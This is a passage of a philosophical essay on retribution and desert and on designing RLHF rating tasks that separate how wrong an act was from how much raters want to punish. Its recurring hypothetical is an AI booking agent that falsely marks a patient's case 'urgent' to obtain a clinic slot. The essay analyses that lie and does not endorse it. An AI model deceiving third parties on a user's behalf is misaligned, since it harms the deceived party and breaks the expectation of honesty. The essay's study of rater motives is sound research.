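The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks desert also has support beyond raw anger. Rosebury (2011), in *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*, quotes his view that "our emotions are often our best route to discovering the truth". Moore trusts an emotion only if a virtuous person would feel it and the judgments it leads to are consistent with one another. One of his examples is a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a nobleman sets his dogs on an eight-year-old boy while the boy's mother watches. When the gentle Alyosha is asked what should happen to the nobleman, he says the man should be shot. Moore argues that the best explanation of such reactions is that the nobleman really does deserve to suffer.

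Moore also appeals to guilt. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) describes a case in which a man kills his girlfriend because she slipped out of his embrace in her sleep. Moore asks readers to imagine having done this themselves, and he thinks they would feel that no suffering could exceed what they deserved. The paper's survey casts doubt on how widely people share Moore's judgments. Wiegman's argument is about anger at other people, so by his own rule he would need a separate argument to discredit the guilt Moore describes. A retributivist can also reverse the parity objection and ask why a developer should trust considered judgments about honesty but not about guilt.

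Rosebury answers that retributivists have an additional step to justify. Moore argues that because someone is responsible for a serious crime, the state ought to make that person suffer. This inference requires two further claims, that responsible offenders deserve to suffer and that the state should act on what they deserve. Rosebury finds the first especially hard to establish, because most people also accept a moral rule against causing suffering. Consequentialists at least treat punishment as an evil that prevents greater ones, but a retributivist has to explain how an offender's suffering becomes good.

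This step can be easy to miss because "deserve" has more than one meaning. Rosebury points out that an author may deserve copyright because the law grants it to authors, or because granting it benefits society. Neither claim implies that the author is a good person. Similarly, a rater who says that a lie deserves a −9 may mean only that the scoring guidelines assign that number to it. Moore, however, needs a kind of desert that exists before any institution sets a rule.

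Rosebury also questions whether emotions can reveal desert. Someone who hallucinates a car knows what would have to be on the road for the experience to be accurate. A member of a lynch mob feels just as strongly that hanging a man would be proper, but it is unclear what fact would make that feeling accurate. Even people who share Alyosha's reaction may feel differently when the offender is in a courtroom and at the mercy of the law. A rater's position is closer to the courtroom case, because the agent can do nothing more in a finished transcript.

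Some of these doubts apply equally to a strong feeling that lying is wrong. But the constraint against lying doesn't have to overcome a rule against causing suffering. Honesty may make the patient wait a few weeks, but nobody who defends it thinks the waiting is good in itself. So even a deontologist has a reason to demand a stronger justification for desert than for honesty. This doesn't refute Moore, who believes that our reactions to terrible crimes already provide that justification. But those reactions are a weaker guide to queue-jumping, and Rosebury notes that Moore himself lets goods such as tolerance and autonomy override the punishment of minor wrongs.

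### Choices, victims and offenders

Constraints and desert also apply to different decisions. The constraint against lying applies when the booking agent is deciding how to answer the clinic. What the agent deserves for lying can't guide that decision, because it hasn't lied yet. Desert becomes relevant afterwards, when someone decides how to treat the liar, and in RLHF that person is the rater. The constraint continues to apply in each of the agent's many later conversations with clinics.

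Constraints can still depend on the past. If the agent has promised to cancel bookings that its patient no longer needs, the promise limits what it may do now. If it has lied, it may owe the clinic a correction. A developer who removed every judgment that mentioned an earlier event would remove these duties along with retribution.

A constraint usually protects someone in particular, in this case the clinic, which could have waived its complaint in advance. Forgiving the agent later would not make the lie permissible. Desert concerns the agent, and for a retributivist like Moore, the agent could deserve to suffer even if the clinic did not want that. The contrast is weaker where a constraint protects nobody who could complain, as with the broken promise to a dead mother. Punishment can also be partly for the victim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives telling victims that someone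 wronged them as one reason for it.

A developer can therefore use intuitions about honesty without using intuitions about desert, although this does not make the intuitions about honesty more reliable. Because training shapes only later behaviour, judgments about what an agent deserved are much less useful in training.

### Whether an AI can deserve anything

Desert also requires somebody to be blameworthy. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that machines will increasingly cause harm for which nobody is. On the standard view he adopts, retributive blame is appropriate only if an agent intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. He doubts that robots have the mental capacities this requires. Their makers may not be culpable either, because a system that learns can behave in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. Even if the makers bear some blame,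 it may be too little to match the harm, and a large team would share it. People will still want to punish someone, and Danaher calls the resulting mismatch a retribution gap.

A retributivist could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, and it gives the developer the clearest answer to the parity objection. Even someone who fully believes in desert should set the 4 points to zero if the booking agent isn't culpable, so the developer only has to show that retributive intuitions don't apply here, not that they are unreliable. The 3 points don't depend on culpability in the same way, because the clinic has a claim not to be deceived whether or not it is appropriate to blame the system that deceives it.

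An agent with no beliefs or intentions can't be culpable, but arguably it can't lie either, which complicates this answer. The developer could avoid the problem by defining the constraint in functional terms, for instance as a ban on trying to get a slot by telling a clinic something that the agent's own records contradict. The developer can use such a rule in training without settling whether the agent has a mind.

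Danaher's doubts fit some systems better than others. He mentions chess programs and facial-recognition software, which don't work as human minds do. A booking agent built on a language model may write out a plan that includes the false claim and the reason for making it. That is some evidence of deception in the functional sense, but it doesn't establish that the agent is conscious or can respond to moral reasons, and Danaher raises doubts about both.

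Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, gives a different reason for denying that machines are responsible. He thinks that a responsible agent must be punishable, and that machines are not because they cannot suffer. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, mention a contrasting proposal by List that AI systems could qualify as responsible in the way corporations do. In their own experiment, 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a military aircraft bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. A human flew the aircraft in one version and an autonomous system flew it in the other. Participants were quite willing to hold the system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Raters may therefore penalise an agent because they think it deserves it, even if no sound theory of desert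 applies to that agent.

Telling raters that the agent can't be blamed might redirect their anger. Danaher warns that people who want retribution and can't find a suitable target may choose an unsuitable one, such as a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. In the clinic case, raters might become angry at the patient and favour outputs that punish him. Manufacturers could also exploit the confusion by making robots that attract blame that belongs to the company.

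One response is to hold senior managers responsible for what their machines do, as military commanders are held responsible for what their troops do. Danaher thinks this could work but might punish people who had no real control. He cites the Japanese general Yamashita, whom a court held responsible for his troops' crimes even though communications with them had broken down. *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) argues that even if autonomous cars never act independently of humans, it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among the humans involved.

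### Penalties that state a norm

A developer who deletes the 4 points may lose more than desert. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. *Punishment as Language* quotes his definition of punishment as a conventional way to express resentment and indignation along with judgments of disapproval. Hard treatment and condemnation usually come together, since imprisonment itself expresses society's disapproval, but Feinberg thought we should distinguish them in analysis.

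If a rater intends part of a low score as censure, that part should be classed with the moral constraint rather than with retribution, even if the rater was angry.

Suppose 1 of the 4 points expresses disapproval that the rater hadn't already counted under honesty, and the other 3 express a wish for the agent to suffer. Removing only those 3 leaves the lie at −6. The lie would then beat the agent that books nothing, which scores −7, about 73% of the time, compared with 88% if the developer removed all 4 points. To make the lie lose in either case, the developer would have to raise the penalty for dishonesty itself above 5 points and defend the higher figure as a judgment about honesty.

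Some philosophical positions keep the disapproval without the suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes communicative retributivism, on which wrongdoers deserve censure, but any hard treatment needs a further purpose, such as deterrence or giving the censure meaning. *The Stance of Moral Protest* goes further and defines blame as protest against what someone did, without any idea of deserved pain. The reasons for protesting include improving the wrongdoer's character, repairing a relationship and protecting others. These reasons all concern future effects, so this kind of blame could fit the purposes of training fairly well. The practical difficulty is that Feinberg's definition includes both resentment and disapproval, and a rater who feels both may not know how many points to assign to each.

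### Limits on punishing people

Sometimes the AI system does the punishing. Suppose the clinic learns that the patient told his agent to lie, and asks its own AI system to respond. One output cancels the whole family's appointments, and another bans the patient for life. A rater marks down the first because the patient's children did nothing wrong, and the second because the patient "didn't deserve that".

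Negative retributivism treats desert only as a limit on punishment. It forbids punishing the innocent, or punishing the guilty out of proportion to what they did, and any reason to punish has to come from a benefit such as deterrence. These limits are constraints on what may be done to people, so a filter that removes retribution from the feedback should keep them. A filter that removed every judgment containing the word "deserve" would also remove judgments that someone doesn't deserve punishment, and could produce a model that punished people more readily.

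Philosophers disagree about whether these limits can survive without a positive belief in desert. Bauer and Poama suggest that if deserved suffering creates no obligation to punish, it is unlikely to work as a limit either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a related problem is that if the most someone may suffer is what they deserve, then they deserve to suffer up to that amount, and people ordinarily have a reason to give others what they deserve. Describing the limit in terms of rights avoids this problem. Everyone has a right not to be made to suffer, and a wrongdoer forfeits part of that right, but the patient's children have not forfeited any of it.

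Proportion is harder to explain on this view. A theory based purely on forfeiture might only weigh the patient's interests against the public's. That would rule out the lifetime ban if the clinic could protect itself by asking him for a doctor's note next time. But if publishing his name and medical history would deter thousands of other people from lying, the balance might favour publishing them, however trivial his lie was. To rule out publication because the lie was trivial, a developer needs a link between the gravity of a wrong and the permissible response, and desert is the most natural source of that link. The developer could still adopt proportionality as a rule in its own right, without rewarding a model for making anyone suffer.

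### Features that should move each penalty

When a case concerns the agent's own breach, a developer can hold expected harm fixed, change one other feature at a time, and ask which part of the penalty should change. Changing the act, or what the agent knew and intended, can affect both the constraint and desert. If a rater's score changes with the agent's remorse while everything relevant to the constraint stays the same, the rater is probably responding to desert.

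In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) examines luck in outcomes through the example of two drunk drivers who lose control on the same kind of ice. One hits only a tree, while the other injures a child. Most of us want to blame the second driver more, although both were equally reckless. Levy thinks that blame evolved to identify people who were likely to stop cooperating, which depends on what they believed and wanted. Because people hide bad motives, he argues, we came to treat harm as evidence of their states of mind, and it still affects our reactions even when we know those states were the same. He concludes that better evidence about a person's state of mind should override the evidence from harm. A rater who can read what the booking agent knew when it made the false claim has such evidence, though the agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that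 influenced its choice. Levy describes his evolutionary account as somewhat speculative, and some retributivists think that results do affect what a wrongdoer deserves.

The entries below follow from these philosophical arguments, and nobody has validated them as a filter for training data.

| Feature that changes | Constraint penalty | Desert penalty | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: the agent asks about cancellations and makes no false claim | Disappears | Disappears | No |
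| Consent: the clinic has invited agents to tick "urgent" to fill slots | Disappears | Disappears if the agent knew of the invitation | Yes: an agent that didn't know may still be blameworthy for trying to deceive |
| Knowledge: the agent has good reason to believe the case is urgent | Disappears, because a sincere mistake is not a lie | Disappears | Yes, for other constraints: some may be possible to breach unknowingly, such as using property without consent |
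| Intention: the agent ticks the wrong box by accident | Disappears for lying | Shrinks or disappears, depending on how careless it was | Yes, for other constraints: intention may affect only blame |
| Offender's identity: a human assistant tells the same lie in the same role | Stays the same | May grow, because the human is more clearly culpable | Yes: an AI may or may not be culpable |
| Remorse: the agent regrets the lie afterwards | Stays the same for the original lie | May shrink | Yes: retributivists differ on whether remorse reduces desert |
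| Luck: the lie displaces a sicker patient whom the agent could not have foreseen | Stays the same | May grow | Yes: Levy thinks it should stay the same |

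## Testing whether raters punish for desert

Before trying to remove deductions for desert from real feedback, a developer has to find out whether raters make them. Asking raters may not reveal this, because they may not know why they gave a low score or may not want to admit that they were getting even. Researchers have therefore set up situations in which punishment can't do any good and watched whether people punish anyway.

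### Punishment the wrongdoer never discovers

In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) gave 111 young men in Zurich the chance to pay to punish strangers. Each man played 54 one-shot games with different anonymous partners. The punisher and a bystander started each game with 5 Swiss francs and could entrust the money to another player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied any money the trustee received by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee chose whether to return nothing, a quarter or a half to one of the two players, and a computer chose for the other. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings, which fell by 0.20 francs for every 0.10 he spent.

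In some games the trustee's choice concerned the punisher's own money, so the punisher was the victim of any unfairness. In others it concerned the bystander's money, and the punisher was only an onlooker, much like a rater who reads about a lie told to a clinic.

The experiment also varied whether the trustee would find out that he had been punished. Both open and hidden punishment took money from him, but he received a letter only about open punishment. He couldn't detect hidden punishment from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had originally received or how much the computer had given back. Punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. Since hidden punishment can't teach the trustee anything, someone who cares only about deterrence has no reason to use it more on unfair trustees than on fair ones.

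Spite or a dislike of inequality could also lead someone to punish in secret, so Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer made both choices. A spiteful or egalitarian player would still punish a trustee who ended up with most of the money, but a retributivist would not, because the trustee had done nothing wrong.

The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's d, a standardised measure on which 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

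| Effect | Victims: chance of punishing | Victims: amount spent | Onlookers: chance of punishing | Onlookers: amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to how much the trustee returned, open games | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Response to how much the trustee returned, hidden games | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Extra response in hidden games when the trustee chose and not the computer | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

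Victims and onlookers both punished unfair trustees in secret, and did so more when the trustee had made the choice himself, but the evidence is weaker for onlookers. Their spending on secret punishment of unfair trustees fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and they spent less than victims did on secretly punishing trustees who had deliberately kept everything (d = 0.52). This suggests that a rater reading about someone else's clinic would be less retributive than a user the agent had deceived.

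Players punished more often and more heavily when the punishment was open than when it was hidden, so they also seemed to value telling trustees that they had broken a norm. But some may have wanted the letter to hurt the trustee. If so, some of the difference between open and hidden punishment was retribution, and the hidden games understate how much retribution there was.

After the games, the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving retribution an average of 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Players who said they cared about deterrence tended to spend more when the trustee would find out (r = 0.42). But self-reported retribution had almost no correlation with the measure of retributive spending (r = 0.02), and it didn't predict any other aspect of how people punished. A developer who asked raters whether they wanted the agent to suffer could therefore get a low average even if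 many of them were punishing for desert.

Bauer and Poama suggest another explanation for hidden punishment: people may punish out of a habit of protecting their reputation, which persists even when nobody is likely to see them. The effect sizes also show only that retributive motives probably contribute something, at least among young men playing for small sums in one city. They don't measure what fraction of a typical penalty is retributive.

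### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Psychologists had already looked for retributive motives in the sentences people give to imaginary criminals. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson did this in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), and Carlsmith did so again in 2006. In this method, researchers vary one feature of a crime that matters for desert, such as its severity, and another that matters for prevention, such as the likelihood of further offences. According to Crockett and colleagues' summary of the results, sentences depended more on the features linked to retribution than on those linked to prevention. Bauer and Poama write that research in this tradition finds that people's sentences follow the gravity of the wrong, even though many of the same people say they punish to deter.

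Severity is an imperfect marker of desert, however, because a consequentialist also has reason to deter serious crimes more strongly than trivial ones. Someone who chooses a long sentence may also be reporting how wrong the crime was, without thinking that the offender's suffering is good in itself. A rater's score of −9 is ambiguous in the same way.

Bauer and Poama ran a survey to test Moore's claim that most people, on reflection, share his retributive judgments. They analysed answers from 881 people recruited online and measured support for retribution in three ways. In response to an open question about the most important aim of punishment, 12% of answers mentioned making offenders suffer, 35% mentioned deterrence and 32% mentioned rehabilitation. When asked to rank five aims, 24% of people put giving offenders what they deserve first, while 34% chose deterrence and 27% chose reintegration.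 But when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if this does no good at all, 70% chose a number above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bauer and Poama trust the first two results more and conclude that retributive judgments are less pervasive than Moore claims. They think some people may have misread the last question. A person might believe that a prison sentence needs a justification other than desert, and that once it has one, the offender deserves the suffering it brings.

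The three results are also compatible, because the questions measure different things. Someone can think that deterrence is the main purpose of punishment and that criminals deserve to suffer anyway. That person would mention deterrence in the open answer and rank it first, then score 8 on the final scale. The ranking matters for Moore's purposes because he thinks desert alone is enough to justify punishment. A developer has a different concern, because a rater who ranks deterrence first may still deduct 4 points for desert on top of everything that deterrence justifies.

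The survey also included an experiment about a rapist who had served ten years in prison and no longer posed any danger. Participants rated how fully justice had been done, from 0 to 10. The rating was about 0.6 points higher when the man had been very unhappy in prison rather than very happy, and about 1.2 points higher when he had written letters of apology and asked to work for an organisation helping victims. His moral change therefore seemed to matter more than his suffering. Bauer and Poama caution that the apology took up more space in the story, which might have made it more noticeable.

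The answer format can change how important desert appears. Watamura, Ioku and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople*, asked 50 Japanese judges and 200 members of the public about a father who had beaten his six-year-old son to death. When participants rated six aims of punishment separately, they rated nearly all of them highly. Retribution came third, and judges and laypeople showed no detectable difference. When the same people had to divide 100 points among four aims, retribution came first in both groups, averaging 48 points from laypeople and 35 from judges.

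Forcing people to choose thus made retribution look more important in Japan but less important in Bauer and Poama's survey, perhaps because the Japanese participants were sentencing one man for a horrifying crime, whereas Bauer and Poama's ranking asked about offenders in general. The Japanese researchers also described retribution as punishment in proportion to the wrong, which people can endorse without wanting anyone to suffer. Raters are more like the Japanese participants because they judge particular transcripts, although a false claim of urgency is unlikely to make them nearly as angry.

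People appear much less punitive in newer experiments with money. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. Participants could pay 10 pence to reduce that player's earnings, usually by 30 pence. About 43% never punished anyone. Of those whose choices exactly fitted a punishment strategy, most seemed to be trying to reduce inequality. Only 11 people fitted the pattern the researchers called revenge.

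That figure doesn't estimate how many people punish for desert, because the researchers defined revenge as punishing any player whose theft had harmed the participant, even when a computer had decided the theft. A retributivist would punish only players who chose to steal, and so would match the patterns labelled deterrent or norm-enforcing instead. Without a hidden condition, the games couldn't distinguish retributivists from people who wanted to change the thieves' behaviour. Still, only 39 participants exactly matched either of those two patterns, and about 41% of the sample matched no pattern.

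Claessens and colleagues are more optimistic about self-knowledge than the Zurich results suggest. People who said they had wanted to punish those who harmed others were more likely to follow the norm-enforcing strategy, and self-reports also matched behaviour for egalitarians and for people who never punished. The match was unclear for deterrence and revenge. Raters may therefore be able to report some of their motives, but the evidence is weakest for the one a developer most needs to identify.

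### Punishing machines

In all these experiments the possible target was a person. Little research has examined whether people want to punish AI, according to Ungless and colleagues, and some of it treats blame and the wish to punish as the same thing. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, for example, the researchers used punishment as a stand-in for blame and acknowledged that they didn't know why participants punished.

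The survey by Lima and colleagues provides the most detail about why people want to punish AI. Its 3,315 participants in the United States read about a harmful act committed by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, their desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They doubted that punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence, but they tended to think the machine could learn from its wrongdoing.

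A developer would want raters to punish for the sake of reform, since feedback is meant to help a system learn. But belief in reform didn't predict how much people wanted to punish (r = −0.02). People who thought punishment would achieve retribution wanted more of it (r = 0.28), as did those who thought it would deter (r = 0.34). Reform may have been the easiest reason to defend rather than the one that motivated people. The correlations can't settle this, because people who already wanted to punish may have convinced themselves that punishment would work.

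People's behaviour towards computers can also differ from their considered views. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their reward so that the computer would get less, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. They might have denied any retributive motive in a questionnaire beforehand.

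Experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) suggest that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it, but feel less strongly afterwards that justice has been done than when they punish a person. A dissatisfied rater might give up on punishing the agent, or might keep giving harsh scores because none feels sufficient.

The setting also matters. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) ran two online studies in which people watched videos of a robot. Participants' willingness to punish it seemed to have more to do with its apparent lack of emotion than with its apparent agency. In a laboratory study, people were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. Raters usually work online and read transcripts from systems they never encounter in person, so the online result may better predict their behaviour.

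None of these studies used people who were producing training data. They make it plausible that raters sometimes penalise an AI agent because they think it deserves punishment, but they don't show how often this happens or how many points it adds to the penalty.

### A test using trained and logged ratings

A developer could adapt the hidden-punishment experiment by using some ratings to train the model and logging others only for research. Nobody has run the design described below.

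The simplest test would tell raters which ratings count and see whether they still give the clinic lie a −9 when the score only goes into a log. A logged rating can't improve the model, but a −9 there wouldn't show that raters are punishing for desert, because they may just be answering honestly how bad the lie was. Logging a rating costs the rater nothing and takes nothing from the agent, whereas the punishers in Zurich paid to make trustees lose real money, even when the trustees didn't know why they had lost it.

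The test therefore needs to measure sanctions separately from judgments of wrongness. Other studies suggest that people can separate such judgments. When Kneer and Christen asked about the bombing of surrendering soldiers, they found no significant difference between human and machine pilots in how wrong people thought the act was. But participants held the human pilot more responsible, with differences ranging from d = 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany. People can also separate responsibility from punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, participants considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's, but did not punish them more.

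In the proposed test, each rater reads a transcript and scores how wrong the agent's act was, from 0 to 10. The instructions explain that this score will never train the model or affect the agent. After giving the score, the rater learns whether their next answer has been randomly assigned to be used for training or only logged. The rater receives a bonus of 50 pence and can spend it on deducting points from the agent, at 5 pence per point. A deduction used for training lowers the reward for what the agent did, while a logged deduction only lowers a balance shown beside the agent's name.

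The transcripts would include the deliberate lie to the clinic and a control in which the clinic's form sends "urgent" automatically, without the agent's knowledge. The patient gets the same early slot in both, but the agent lies only in the first. Raters with different motives for penalizing the agent should therefore differ in how they deduct points across the two transcripts.

| Motive for the deduction | Deliberate lie, trained | Deliberate lie, logged | Automatic "urgent", logged |
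|---|---|---|---|
| To guide the model's later behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| To give the agent what it deserves | Yes | Yes | No |
| To express dislike of the agent or of the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To report again that the act was wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

Raters who punish for desert and raters who only report wrongness a second time would produce the same pattern, so the control isn't enough to separate them. The developer could separate them by varying the agent's remorse, which should affect desert but not wrongness. Suppose two groups of raters see the same lie, but one group also sees a private note the agent wrote after the booking, regretting what it did. Both groups give the lie a 6 for wrongness, but they deduct an average of 4 logged points without the note and 2 with it. Neither the wrongness score nor a wish to train the model would explain that difference. Some of the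 2 points deducted despite the note might also be for desert, since remorse may not cancel all of it.

With many raters and transcripts, the developer could estimate these effects together:

deduction = a + bW + cT + dU + e(T × U)

W is the wrongness score, T is 1 if the deduction will train the model and 0 if it will only be logged, and U is 1 if the agent shows no remorse and 0 if it does. The coefficient d, the test's main measure of desert, is the extra deduction for an unrepentant agent when the model can't learn from it, among raters who think the act equally wrong. The coefficient e is how much more a lack of remorse matters when the deduction trains the model, perhaps because raters think an unrepentant agent needs more correction. If remorse makes the lie itself seem less wrong and the wrongness question measures this poorly, d will be too large. Asking about wrongness in two different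 ways would help detect this.

The result could also be misleading if raters take less care with logged answers because nothing depends on them. To check, the developer could add transcripts with non-moral faults, such as a booking in the wrong date format, and see whether those answers also become less consistent. Raters might also doubt that the log stays out of training, so the developer would need to ask them about this afterwards. In the study by Claessens and colleagues, only 62% of participants believed that their choices had real consequences for others. The instructions also have to be true. If the developer used the trained deductions only on an experimental copy of the model, to keep retribution out of the product, the instructions would have to say so, and raters might then care less about guiding that copy.

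Raters might also make a deduction to send a message to whoever reads the log. Crockett and colleagues note that a chance to express disapproval can substitute for inflicting a loss. Letting raters write a free comment to the developers before they decide on a deduction should partly satisfy this motive, though it may work better for some people than for others. Mutaf and Molnar (2026) found in *Punishing to Communicate or Retaliate?* that American and Turkish participants who valued honour more tended to have a weaker wish to communicate and a stronger wish to retaliate.

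Deductions that raters must pay for are more like punishment and less like ordinary ratings, which are free. In the games that Claessens and colleagues ran, 72% of the people who never punished said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free, although agreement was low across the whole sample. A paid test could therefore miss mild retributive feelings that affect everyday ratings. The developer could also run a free version and rely more on the remorse comparison there, because raters can more easily use free deductions as a second wrongness score.

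The test would also need many more than 111 raters. That number was barely enough to detect hidden spending by onlookers in Zurich, where the unfairness involved real money and the target was human. Retribution against a booking agent may well be weaker. Some raters should judge transcripts in which the agent lied to them, since victims were more retributive than onlookers.

Raters who want to punish might still make no logged deductions, because they think lowering an AI agent's balance is pointless if the agent can't suffer from it. A comparison group could help test this by judging paid volunteers who play the booking assistant in a game, with the option of secretly reducing the volunteers' real bonuses. If raters secretly punished the volunteers but not the agent, the developer would have evidence that they are retributive towards people but not towards machines. That would be reassuring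 about how they score the agent's lies, but not about how they score transcripts in which the agent has a chance to punish a human.

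## Wording the rating task to separate wrongness from punishment

Raters who want to punish an agent can still give useful feedback about constraints if the rating form has separate questions for how wrong the act was and how much punishment they want. Much of the evidence that people judge these separately comes from research on luck. Whether a careless or malicious act does damage often depends on chance, and the damage affects how much punishment people want more than how wrong they think the act was.

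### Beliefs, desires and outcomes

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gave people short stories that varied whether someone believed an act would cause harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. She may or may not expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, and may or may not want it to. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. The 64 stories covered every combination of these facts in eight settings. Each participant read eight stories and answered only one kind of question, with 160 people per question. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average answers each fact explained.

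| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

If raters judge AI agents in the same way, their ratings of how wrong the clinic lie was should depend mainly on what the agent knew and was trying to do, while their ratings of blame should also depend on whether a sicker patient lost a slot.

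In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner lets go of her metal in time but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. People blamed and punished Jenny less for a failed attempt in this version than when nobody got hurt. Cushman explains this with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and trace it to whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the act and examine the person's state of mind. In his account, when the first process leads to a different cause, people let Jenny off. Raters might similarly go easier on the booking agent if a computer fault at the clinic had made the sicker patient lose the slot than if no patient had lost one.

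Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, points out that Cushman told participants what each person believed and wanted, whereas people usually have to infer this and may infer worse motives when the result is bad. A rater reading a transcript also has to infer it, so the form should show what information the agent had when it acted.

### One ending or both

Later studies suggest that wrongness judgments are less stable than Cushman's 3% implies, at least when people see only one outcome. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery described a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. He either drowns or is still standing there when she returns. One group of 196 people each read one ending, while another 95 read both and judged each mother.

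*Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (Skoczeń, 2023) used the same two designs for a deliberate wrong. A botanist poisons her neighbour's tree, has second thoughts and applies an antidote, which either works or fails. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń) described a farmer who spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. Either no flood comes, or one kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the effect of the bad ending as Cohen's d.

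| Story | Endings each person saw | Permissibility | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath (Kneer and Machery) | One | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Bath (Kneer and Machery) | Both | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Tree (Skoczeń) | One | Not asked | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Tree (Skoczeń) | Both | Not asked | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Flood (Kneer and Skoczeń) | One | Not asked | Not asked | 0.70 | 1.18 |
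| Flood (Kneer and Skoczeń) | Both | Not asked | Not asked | 0.49 | 0.63 |

In every row, the outcome affected punishment more than it affected the other judgments. The effects on permissibility, and on the wrongness of poisoning the tree, were too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who saw both endings of the bath story, 96% judged the two mothers' acts equally permissible and 89% judged them equally wrong, but only 64% gave the mothers equal punishment.

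The outcome affected judgments of wrongness in the bath story largely because it changed how people saw the risk. In a follow-up, people who read that the boy died put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was safe. Those who read that he died also thought the mother more negligent. The botanist's act was deliberate, so negligence was hardly relevant. The clinic lie is deliberate too, which suggests that judgments of its wrongness will be fairly stable across outcomes. An agent that ticks "urgent" by accident is more like the mother. But these are only a few stories, and they differ in other ways.

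Cushman found that judgments of blame followed much the same pattern as judgments of punishment, while Kneer and Machery found that they were closer to judgments of wrongness. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that the wording may explain the difference, since Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved and the later studies asked how "blameworthy" the person was. A developer who wants to know how much punishment a rater favours should therefore ask about punishment directly.

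A punishment score that rises with the damage may be retributive, but Skoczeń notes that it also fits the theory that punishment teaches people to behave differently in future. These experiments help a developer choose a question that is less sensitive to luck, but the developer still needs the kind of test described in the previous section to tell whether raters are judging what someone deserves.

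### Asking about permissibility first

On the form, raters could first judge whether the act was permissible given what the agent knew, and then how much blame or punishment the agent deserves. "Permissible" is probably better than "wrong". In four experiments with 1,438 people, summarised on PhilArchive, participants judged some behaviour both morally wrong and permissible. Their judgments about individual rights predicted whether they called it permissible, while their assessments of character predicted whether they called it wrong. So asking about permissibility should direct raters' attention to the clinic's right to honest treatment, whereas asking about wrongness may also pick up their dislike of a sly agent.

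Asking the questions separately may matter more than their order. Cushman's participants each answered only one kind of question, and Kneer and Machery randomized the order of their questions. When Kneer and Machery asked 320 people in the abstract whether luck should affect each of the four judgments, the order made no detectable difference. They didn't test whether thinking about blame first makes people stricter about what is permissible, so putting the permissibility question first is an easy precaution.

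A yes-or-no answer would not distinguish a fib about an appointment from a lie about a drug allergy. Cushman's seven-point scale from "permissible" to "forbidden" would keep some of that information. But if two outputs are both rated fully permissible, the ratings don't indicate which is better. The developer would still need an ordinary comparison for such pairs, and a rater could express blame in that comparison instead.

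### Controlling what raters see

Hiding the outcome would prevent it from biasing the rater, but it would also hide some evidence, because a bad result can reveal a risk that the rater would otherwise have missed. Nobes et al. (2023) found that worse outcomes made people judge accidents more harshly mainly because the person seemed more negligent, and they discuss whether this is hindsight bias or reasonable updating. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a similar "backwards inference" from what happened to what the person was thinking. Levy suggests that people make such inferences automatically, and that these affect their judgments of blame but not of wrongness. If he is right, hiding the outcome should do fairly little harm to the permissibility answers.

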